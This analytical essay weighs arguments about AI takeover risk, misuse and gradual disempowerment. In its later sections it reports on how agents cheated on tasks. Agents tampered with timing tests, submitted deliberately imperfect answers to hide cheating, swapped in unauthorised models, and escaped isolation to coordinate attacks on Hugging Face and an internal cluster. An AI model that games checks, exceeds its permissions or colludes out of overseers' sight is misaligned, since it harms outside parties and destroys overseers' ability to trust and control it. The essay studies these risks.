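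Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine a more sweeping claim, that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They call this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They set out a representative argument for it:

1. People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms.
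2. An AI with a badly specified goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. They might also resist, which gives the AI a reason to remove them early.
4. Restrictions would fail against a sufficiently powerful AI, which could work through people, copy itself elsewhere, dismantle the restrictions or do something nobody had foreseen.

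The claim depends mainly on the phrase "to the extreme". Even the AI that wants to sit in a chair for five minutes might, if it pursued that goal without limit, keep guarding against ever smaller chances of interruption. Kovarik and his coauthors distinguish this claim about what happens when a goal is pursued to the extreme from a prediction that AI will cause extinction, and they take no position on whether the claim is true.

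Kovarik and colleagues also doubt that anyone could easily test the argument. A mathematical model that did so would have to let the AI take apart nearly anything in its environment, including whatever enforces its restrictions, and represent human extinction without treating "human" and "harm" as simple labels. It would also have to be simple enough for experts to solve, and each realistic feature makes that harder. If they are right, current science might be unable to detect the danger even if it is real. That is a reason not to rely on the claim, but also not to dismiss it for lack of proof.

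### The sceptics' case about drives

Some well-known sceptics reject the idea that a clever machine would want power. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), complains that people project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He sees intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that being clever doesn't supply the goal. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador make an evolutionary version of the argument. They say that animals evolved a survival instinct, which leads to an impulse to dominate others, and that AI has neither because it never needed to evolve.

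This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to resent their masters. However, Bostrom largely shares Pinker's premise that high intelligence can accompany almost any final goal. Pinker infers from it that an intelligent machine has no particular reason to want to rule, whereas Bostrom infers that nobody can count on the machine wanting what people want, and that power would be useful to it in any case. The coffee robot has no survival instinct either. To answer Bostrom, a sceptic has to show that an AI could find power useful and still not take it.

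Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, comes closer to doing this. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) points out that a system can promote a goal without seizing every opportunity to do so. Her spectrum runs from an ordinary thermostat to a system that builds a mining empire to pay for keeping a room at 68 degrees. Many useful systems could fall well short of that extreme. Grace imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of "if this, then do that" rules. It would have no tendency to look for strange new ways to tidy the house.

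Economic pressure might favour machines of that kind. If single-minded systems tend to do damage, customers have a reason to avoid them, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But systems that can plan and act alone can replace more human labour, so developers also have a reason to build them. Grace doesn't deny this, but she argues that nobody has measured how strong these pressures are, or how single-minded an AI would have to be before it became dangerous.

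Grace makes a similar point about values. People disagree with one another even after careful thought, so an AI's values could differ somewhat from a given person's without being worse than those of many other people. Leaving boredom out of an account of human values might lead to a terrible future, but a system that learns from examples seldom makes that kind of mistake. She notes that AI-generated faces almost never lack noses. The comparison is weaker for a system that understands it is in training and pretends to have the right values, because its real values could be almost anything. Grace recognises this exception, which worries Karnofsky most.

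### From useful power to catastrophic power

Philosophers have examined Bostrom's inference from what would help an agent to what it will do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one because he values his time more than the money. A rational agent considers the drawbacks of pursuing something, the chance of failure and the alternatives. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to enhance its own intelligence first, because that would delay the delivery.

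Defenders sometimes reply that gaining power would cost a superintelligent AI very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the AI's desires. This is only partly convincing, because a more capable AI would also fail less often, whatever it wants.

To see how much follows from rationality alone, Gallow imagines choosing an AI's desires at random. He finds that the AI would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. These leanings are slight. An AI with three options might pick a favoured one more than a third of the time but less than half. He finds no general leaning towards survival or acquiring resources. Even the leaning towards preserving desires is open to dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a rational agent need not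 preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the leading accounts don't support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that AI systems might find power useful, and even pursue some of it, without being willing to disempower humanity to get more. Thorstad gives himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An existential catastrophe requires an AI that gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or values something else so much that it outweighs everything people would lose. Misalignment alone doesn't guarantee this, since even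 an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned.

Karnofsky had anticipated the comparison with people. He agrees that at least some humans wouldn't take over the world if they could, because it would feel wrong, but he suspects developers would find it very hard to train that restraint into an AI reliably. Thorstad is more optimistic, partly because language models learn from text covering most of human knowledge and can explain why a harmful plan is wrong. But an AI can understand what people consider wrong without being guided by it, and on Karnofsky's account the same understanding would help it deceive them. The two therefore disagree mainly about what training does, a disagreement that can't be resolved by analysing the concept of power.

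Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. It is based on counting the ways to assign rewards to the states an agent could end up in. Suppose a very patient agent can either shut down for good, which leaves it in one state, or enter a room where it can settle in any of three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. In 18 of them the highest reward is in the room, so the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. More generally, keeping more options open tends to be optimal under most arrangements of the rewards.

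Thorstad tests this kind of counting by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has twelve states and the room still has three, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 80 per cent of arrangements. By the same reasoning, most AIs would choose to enter Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to avoid. If a defender objects that a sophisticated AI would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the AI would do, in Dreamland or anywhere else.

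Treating an agent's values as a random draw has a more general problem. Someone who meets an old lady could rob, blackmail or murder her instead of helping her across the road, but adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one. His values come from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, and an AI's values would come from its training. Thorstad concludes that any argument showing that AI systems will seek dangerous amounts of power needs substantial assumptions about how they work and what they have learned. Sienicki and Sienicki add that even a real incentive to keep running doesn't establish that an AI would resist shutdown, because the AI would also need to act on the incentive and have some means of interfering.

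These criticisms considerably weaken the claim that power-seeking follows from intelligence and almost any goal. But Gallow and Thorstad mostly show that existing arguments prove less than their supporters thought. They don't show that power-seeking is improbable in the systems people will actually build, so the probability of an attempt remains open.

### When power is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney defends part of the thesis. He counts one position as more powerful than another if it lets an agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He proves that, on several versions of this definition, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. However, we can't always tell which position is more powerful without knowing the agent's goals.

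For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an AI cares about only one of them and is indifferent among the rest. It can either rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a one in six chance. If the AI wants to avoid the outcome it cares about, it would rule that outcome out. If it wants that outcome to happen, it would raise its chance to a half, because ruling out a different outcome would only raise it to a third. So we can't use a general tendency to seek power to predict which option an AI with unknown goals would take.

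Instrumental convergence predicts AI behavior better when an AI could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal-directed AI of the kind Tarsney models would find this tempting, unless it already expected a very good outcome or seeking power had very serious drawbacks. In a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't get anything close to absolute power, instrumental convergence might be of little use for predicting what AI systems would do.

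This matters for conditional analysis because the feasibility of an attack affects an AI's propensity to attempt one. If an AI could take over the world easily and safely, a much wider range of goals would give it a reason to try. A sceptic who becomes convinced that an attack would succeed therefore also has some reason to think an attempt more likely. But an AI with only a moderate chance of beating humanity is far from having near-absolute power, and failure might be ruinous for it. Tarsney leaves open how likely an AI would be to take that risk.

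Seeking power doesn't always mean taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, so each has complete power over the order without taking power from the others. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, which seems more realistic for a misaligned AI. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that states seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI might likewise spare humanity, though it could still leave people permanently powerless.

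### A person who gives the order

None of this matters if a human supplies the objective. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that training an AI to follow instructions more faithfully does not protect against misuse, because the harm comes from the instruction itself.

Sienicki and Sienicki model what a user can achieve as a function of the user's skill, the AI's capability and access to other resources. Measuring uplift, the extra capability that AI provides, requires comparing people who use AI with similar people who use ordinary tools and sources. A test of knowledge isn't enough, because someone might answer far more biology questions with an AI's help and still fail in a laboratory.

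The philosopher Émile Torres has written about the kinds of people who might want to end humanity. They include religious believers who think the world must be destroyed before a better one can begin, extreme environmentalists who see humans as a plague on the planet, people who believe that only ending all life can end suffering, and lone killers with a grudge against everyone. Torres faults research on existential risk for studying the tools of destruction while neglecting the agents who might use them. This criticism applies to any study that examines a weapon in detail but assumes that someone will use it.

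Sincere motives of this sort are rare, and many people who talk about human extinction would never kill anyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for instance, asks people to stop having children. But among billions of people, even a very rare motive could be present somewhere. Suppose one adult in a hundred million, or about 60 people, would kill everyone if they could. If AI gave each of them an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 45 per cent. If it gave each a one in a million chance, that would fall to about 0.006 per cent. The figures are invented to illustrate why feasibility matters so much when willing attackers almost certainly exist.

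Most people who might direct an AI to kill on a large scale would have narrower aims than killing everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies catastrophes that kill all or almost all humans by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, individuals or an AI. In its scenario for states, rival countries give drone fleets automatic rules for defending their borders. One violation triggers a counterattack that crosses another country's limits, and the war escalates until almost everyone is dead. In its scenario for institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps a vaccine to protect its staff and to bargain with. The bargaining fails and most people die.

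Neither the states nor the company wanted to end humanity, but Critch and Tsimerman count both cases as intentional. They draw on the legal rule that someone who means to kill one person is also guilty of murdering any bystanders who die. So an "intentional" catastrophe in their taxonomy doesn't require the objective of extinction, which is on the RAND team's list. They also set a lower threshold for deaths, since they include catastrophes that kill almost everyone. A company that had vaccinated its own employees would have no reason to hunt down the last survivors, and good reason to keep some people alive.

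### Catastrophe without an attack

Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional scenario begins with language models handling business correspondence. Cheap humanoid robots follow, and many people come to think of them as friends. Some countries grant robots legal rights and eventually let them stand for office. Robots take over most jobs and become the main producers and buyers. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People no longer have the money or the votes to prevent this, and most of them starve.

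Machines in the scenario do kill humans who take up arms in protest, but those deaths come late, and the main cause of extinction is an economy that has stopped serving people. The scenario is weak evidence about how likely such an extinction is, because it requires governments across the world to let their citizens lose their income, their political influence and finally their food. Critch and Tsimerman present it as a possibility to be avoided and don't estimate its probability.

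In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a broader danger they called "gradual disempowerment", in which humanity might slowly lose control of the large systems it depends on, such as the economy, politics and culture. People have some influence over these systems partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI could fill those roles, people would lose much of their influence, even if no AI tried to take it. Such a catastrophe belongs in P(E | not A), the part of the risk that a study of attacks omits.

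Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people delegate decisions all the time, and that a society that relies heavily on AI isn't disempowered if it can still challenge the decisions, replace the systems or change the rules. In their view, the loss becomes existential only when people permanently lose any realistic way of regaining their influence. This could happen even if people kept formal authority and lived comfortably. Someone who predicts this outcome therefore has to explain why people would fail to reverse it at every stage, including the early stages, when reversing it would be fairly easy.

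Competition is one possible explanation. A company might prefer to keep people in charge of an important decision but hand it to an AI because rivals that have done so are moving faster. Each company could act reasonably, yet together they could produce an outcome that none of them wanted. Responsibility can also be divided so finely among developers, managers and regulators that nobody assesses the whole arrangement. But neither process has to end in disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that competitors sometimes benefit from being reliable, that laws can change their incentives, and that divided responsibility can provide useful checks.

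Many people in these scenarios have motives such as profit, convenience or national security, but none of them needs a motive for harming humanity. The same can be true of an AI, which blurs the boundary between an attack and an unintended catastrophe. An AI that covers the farmland to generate electricity doesn't intend to kill anyone, so Critch and Tsimerman would call the resulting deaths unintentional. If the AI kills people first to stop them switching it off, Critch and Tsimerman would call the deaths intentional.

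In both cases, however, the AI might be trying to gain lasting control of the world, which would count as an attempt in a conditional analysis. Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy divides catastrophes by whether anyone meant to kill, while the formula with P(A) divides them by whether an AI made an attempt. Both cover every case, but their categories don't match. An analyst who took the probability of an AI attack from the formula and the probability of an unintentional catastrophe from the taxonomy could easily count the same event twice.

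### Adding up the sources

A long list of possible motives doesn't show that an attempt is likely. The chance that at least one source produces an attempt can't exceed the sum of their separate chances:

P(A) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance that the first source produces an attempt, and so on. Ten sources with a one in ten thousand chance each give at most a one in a thousand chance of an attempt, while a single source can give a one in five chance. Someone who leaves the motive open still has to argue that at least one source is reasonably probable, or that there are a great many sources whose chances add up.

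Instrumental convergence is one possible source of a motive, however many goals are used to illustrate it. Writers on the subject mention AIs that want to make paperclips, calculate the digits of pi or collect signs of human approval. This variety doesn't make a takeover attempt more likely, though it can make a dangerous AI seem almost inevitable. Any particular AI has only one overall set of goals, so the chance that it attempts a takeover is an average over the goals it might have, weighted by how likely it is to have each. If every goal on the list would lead to an attempt 1 per cent of the time, the overall chance is 1 per cent however long the list is. The argument for worrying about each goal also depends on the same step, from finding power useful to taking it at humanity's expense. If Thorstad is right about that step, all of these goals become much less worrying.

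Human misuse doesn't depend on that step, so it is a separate source. The two probabilities aren't entirely independent, though, because one decision by a developer can affect both. An AI that obeys every order may be less likely to pursue its own goals but more useful to a murderous owner.

The sources of motive also produce attackers with different resources and objectives. An AI acting on its own goals might have access to many computers but have to hide from the people who run them. A government could use its own army and factories openly, at least within its borders. A small group with a grudge might have only a restricted commercial model and a rented room. The AI might want control, the government might want lasting dominance over other countries, and the group might want everyone dead.

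| Source of the motive | Chance of an attempt | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Chance of catastrophe from this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI seeking control for its own ends | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| A government using AI to rule the world permanently | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| A small group using AI to kill everyone | 30% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

If the sources are independent, the chance of at least one attempt is about 38 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is about 1.3 per cent. Suppose an analyst has studied only the AI acting for itself and found that it would succeed 40 per cent of the time. Multiplying 38 per cent by 40 per cent gives about 15 per cent, more than ten times too high. This is because most of the 38 per cent comes from the small group, while the 40 per cent applies only to the much more capable AI. An analyst who had studied only the small group would underestimate the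 risk, at about 0.04 per cent.

Some findings about feasibility apply to every source. The RAND team's conclusion about nuclear warheads holds whether the attacker is an AI, a government or a terrorist. Its conclusion about geoengineering is harder to transfer because it depends on the attacker having to hide the factories, and a government that controlled its own inspectors might have much less need to hide them.

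## What is known about the motives of real AI systems

The example above used an invented figure of 2 per cent for the chance of an AI trying to seize control for its own ends. Nobody can measure the real chance, because no existing system could take control of humanity. But researchers can observe how often today's systems take harmful steps when they have the opportunity, and look for the reasons.

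### What a system can do and what it tends to do

People who test AI systems distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "propensity" more broadly, to cover how often AI systems use abilities that could undermine human control and why they do so, which includes motive.

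One clear success is enough to establish that a system has a capability, but a propensity is a rate, so evaluators have to observe the system many times to estimate it and may still miss rare behaviour. If a system behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that it misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 trials.

The rate also changes with the situation. In a hypothetical example, 1 per cent of an AI's tasks are impossible, and it lies about finishing 30 per cent of those but only 0.1 per cent of the rest. Overall, it lies on 0.4 per cent of its tasks, and three-quarters of the lies come from the impossible ones. An evaluator would report a rate of 0.1 per cent after testing only ordinary tasks, or 30 per cent after testing only impossible ones. Both measurements would be accurate, but a company could not use either one alone to predict how often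 the AI would lie at work.

A model's propensities also generally depend on its instructions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers used prompts to push language models towards or away from traits such as introversion. For most combinations of model and trait, the correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9. One exception was Llama 3.2, which stayed reluctant to offer opinions outside its knowledge even when prompts encouraged it to. A test under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence about a model's propensities under another.

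A system can have too much or too little of a propensity, whereas more of a capability is always better for the task. For example, an assistant that answers only when it is certain will refuse reasonable questions, while one too willing to guess will make things up. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each test item a lower and an upper limit, and estimate a system's propensity from how it performs on items with different limits. These measurements seem to capture something real, but not much so far. Adding them to measurements of capability slightly improved predictions of models' performance on unfamiliar kinds of task, and made no detectable difference on familiar ones.

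Asking an AI system about its motives is not a reliable way to learn them. Researchers began by giving language models survey questions about their values, but *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that models' stated preferences often differ from their behaviour, as people's do.

A system's behaviour can be hard to interpret because the system may recognise that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites models that can tell testing from real use. Many tests also put the model in a fictional scenario, and *Instrumental Choices* (2026) warns that the model may be playing a role instead of showing how it would behave at work. In one set of experiments, models in fictional companies leaked information and resorted to extortion, and they behaved differently when researchers changed how much the situation looked like a test.

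Evaluators also cannot infer a model's propensity to do harm from its capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) examines what models would do under pressure if they had dangerous tools, and its results suggest that general capability has little connection to how safely a model behaves. This counts against both the hope that more capable systems will behave better and the assumption that they will be more willing to do harm.

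### METR's study of four AI companies

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026. The report covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. An agent is an AI that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' chains of thought, the text that a model writes while working through a problem. They also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored their agents.

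METR investigated whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Motive meant whether agents might attempt harmful actions, so this part of the study is mostly about propensity. Means (what harmful actions the agents could take) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards) together determine feasibility. METR therefore examined both whether agents might make an attempt and whether it could succeed, which a conditional analysis doesn't do. However, the event it studied was much smaller than a takeover.

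Most of the evidence on motive in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) came from what agents had done. METR collected incidents from companies' public documents, from private reports by the companies and from its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and by what it had done to avoid detection. METR also considered what behaviour the companies' training rewarded and what the companies had found when they tried to provoke misbehaviour. It put little weight on propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations, which seems right because it is hard to tell what a model's behaviour in a fictional scenario means.

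METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

Rob Wiblin describes several of the cases in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). One agent was asked to make a program run faster and instead tampered with the test that timed it. Another obtained the answers and submitted a deliberately imperfect version, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal the cheating. On one programming task, once METR had made it hard enough, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts. Companies report much lower rates for their models, according to Wiblin because cheating becomes this common only on very difficult or impossible tasks.

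The same habit could lead an agent to take computing power. In one test, Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. It noted that the scorer checked only the results, searched online for a free model and used that instead. Agents often have limited computing power, so Wiblin thinks an agent that started a rogue deployment in mid-2026 would do so mainly to get more computing power and finish its task. The introduction to his piece describes such deployments as serving the models' "own independent goals", which sounds much more ambitious than his explanation.

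METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company was determined to shut it down. The agents were very good at software work when they could easily check their progress, and much worse at stealth and strategic judgement.

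METR attributes the limit to a lack of means, but the evidence on motive also suggests such a limit. An agent that takes extra computing power to finish a task has no obvious reason to keep it once the task is over. Agents would need a longer-lasting goal to resist shutdown for months, and METR found no real case of an agent acting on one.

That finding depends partly on what the companies noticed and chose to share. The companies could withdraw from the study without an announcement, and they could ask METR to remove confidential details. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its conclusions. But it didn't need the companies' approval to publish, and it stands by its conclusions. It expects rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop as agents improve, and tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

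### The Hugging Face intrusion

About two months after METR published its study, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. In each task, an AI has to get past a program's defences in a specified way and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet.

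Some agents got around both restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised shared message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers obtained a limited amount of private data, and no human had told any of the agents to do these things.

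About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The trouble began with tasks that the agents couldn't do. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the specified way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

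Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating. But they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. They spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, and many hoped that data held by Hugging Face would help them understand the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the answers they already had would have passed, and the attack did not improve their scores.

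### What the agents were trying to achieve

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, who wrote the notes on deaths from an AI takeover, works at Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", not by stealing answers.

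They also had an AI classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought for joining the attack. All 100 joined during the busiest hour, and each could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
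| To explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons overlap so much that these counts can't show which mattered more. The AI classified about 60 per cent of the agents as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent as mainly interested in solutions or earlier attempts. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident, but agrees that beliefs about the scorer led many of the agents to continue. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test.

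The percentages are rough. The investigators didn't have time to check the classification carefully, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to do it. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so it may have made the agents' reasons look better than they were.

Many agents knew they were doing something they shouldn't. One reasoned that attacking outside systems went beyond its assignment, but concluded "We should continue" because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few refused to take part. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate a real person, although both were using a system that agents had broken into. Wijk and colleagues found that such ethical doubts rarely changed what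 the agents did.

None of the reasons in the table is hostility to Hugging Face or to people in general. The investigators searched for attempts to deceive humans and found few, mostly weak ones, such as misleading descriptions attached to malicious files. The agents' reasoning was much more often about getting past automatic checks, because they had to pass these to reach the next step. An evaluator who had screened this model for malice towards people would probably have found very little, even though the model attacked another company.

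These agents behaved badly because they knew they were taking a test. Evaluators often worry about the opposite effect, in which a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

### Is "motive" the right word?

In a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. A commenter on a forum copy of the post thought the problem might be simpler than the talk of motivations suggested. On this reading, the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all help with that.

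OpenAI's own explanation uses little psychology. It lists patterns of behaviour, including cheating for reward and persisting with impossible tasks, and traces them to training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they should have left alone, and the training then reinforced this. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. On this view, an agent attacks because training has strengthened the steps that lead to attacks, and the word "motive" adds only the suggestion that the agent has a mind.

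The agents' own words might not accurately explain what produced their behaviour. Some wrote that helping the others would be "altruistic", but language models learn to write from human text, and a person in that position might say the same thing.

These are good reasons not to attribute ambition or loyalty to the agents. But if a motive is any goal that explains an act, they are weaker reasons to stop using the word "motive", because "trying very hard to complete the task" would count as one. The commenter disagrees with the investigators less than the comment's tone suggests.

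An explanation should include a goal if the goal helps predict what the agent would do in other circumstances. If the agents wanted only to pass the test, convincing them that their existing answers were good enough should have stopped the attack. If some also wanted to help their peers, or had picked up a habit of breaking into things, they might have carried on. Anyone with access to the model could test this fairly easily, but the investigators could not, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted research access.

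Some evidence suggests that the agents had motives besides passing the test. Agents near the end of their allotted computing sometimes ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of success, to get information for other agents. OpenAI found that some had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. Agents also picked up goals from each other. One hesitated because it had no authority to harm real systems, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to.

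### From these cases to an attack on humanity

Neither METR's study nor the Hugging Face incident involved an attempt to kill or control humanity, but both undermine the argument that an AI must be hostile to people before it would harm them. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent was trying to pass a test and treated Hugging Face only as a place that might hold useful information.

Instrumental convergence predicts that agents with narrow tasks will want resources and access, and 66 of the 100 agents showed an interest in shared infrastructure or login details. This supports the modest version of the thesis, that agents find such things useful and pursue some of them. It gives little support to the step Thorstad questions, from wanting some power to disempowering humanity to get more, because an agent that wants a pass mark has little use for power after its work is marked.

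The lack of known attempts by AIs to gain long-term power is mildly reassuring. Karnofsky would say that AIs with such an ambition would wait until they could win, and METR's agents had no prospect of winning anything large. But waiting takes patience and concealment, and METR found that agents were poor at concealment. If many of them had wanted lasting power in early 2026, some would probably have tried clumsily to get it, as they tried clumsily to cheat. This argument will get weaker as agents get better at hiding what they do.

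The incident is more worrying as evidence about whether AIs would act together, which Karnofsky's scenario requires. The investigators saw no sign that the agents exploited each other's work, even though each had its own task to pass and their goals therefore conflicted to some extent. They also found that no agent had tried to alert a human and that only three to six had considered it.

Nearly all of the 1,200 agents were copies of one model, so their silence is less surprising than it would be if they had decided independently. Some also remarked that they had no way to reach a person, which may partly explain the silence. The agents sometimes got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop, but by cooperating they still did things that the investigators doubt a single agent could have done.

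After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. This suggests that much of the danger came from unusual conditions, which companies can change. But the lower rate doesn't make the danger negligible, because a hundred times as many opportunities would cancel a hundredfold fall. OpenAI is also training its models to recognise broken tasks and stop, although this, like any training against visible misbehaviour, might partly teach them to hide it.

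Nobody knows how these tendencies will change in more capable systems. Fewer tasks will be impossible for a better model, so it may have less reason to cheat, but people will also give it harder tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the evidence is still too limited to determine reliably whether today's capabilities and propensities would develop into a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates existing experiments by whether they measure what they claim to and whether their results apply outside the laboratory. It finds only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, which it attributes to immature tests rather than low risk.

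The Hugging Face investigation was also limited to seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on. These did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or what the agents did inside OpenAI's own network between 13 and 19 July, when they gained full control of a research cluster. Knowing why they took control of the cluster would be more relevant to the chance of a takeover attempt than anything known about their interest in the scorer.

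## Which decisions can be made without knowing the motive

Officials may have to respond to an attack before anyone knows why it happened. RAND researchers, including Michael Vermeer of the extinction study, have run exercises to see how American officials might cope. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

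### The Robot Insurgency exercises

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the opening turn, they learned of a huge cyberattack on the United States. It had hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The players had to recommend a response without being told who was responsible.

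In the next turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories, "without known motives".

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

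They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" responses:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once AI agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. They therefore wanted the government to prepare backup systems for finance, food and health care in advance, along with a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them. Some also wanted a communication system that the attacker could not have compromised. The government would have to begin these preparations before there was an attacker to identify.

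"No-regret" slightly overstates the case for these measures. A measure can be right whoever the attacker is and still be a mistake if the attack turns out to be small. Isolating a data centre, for example, cuts off any hospitals and banks that rely on it, and the players admitted they didn't know how much damage their emergency measures would do. A switch that let officials stop every delivery robot might also let an attacker stop them.

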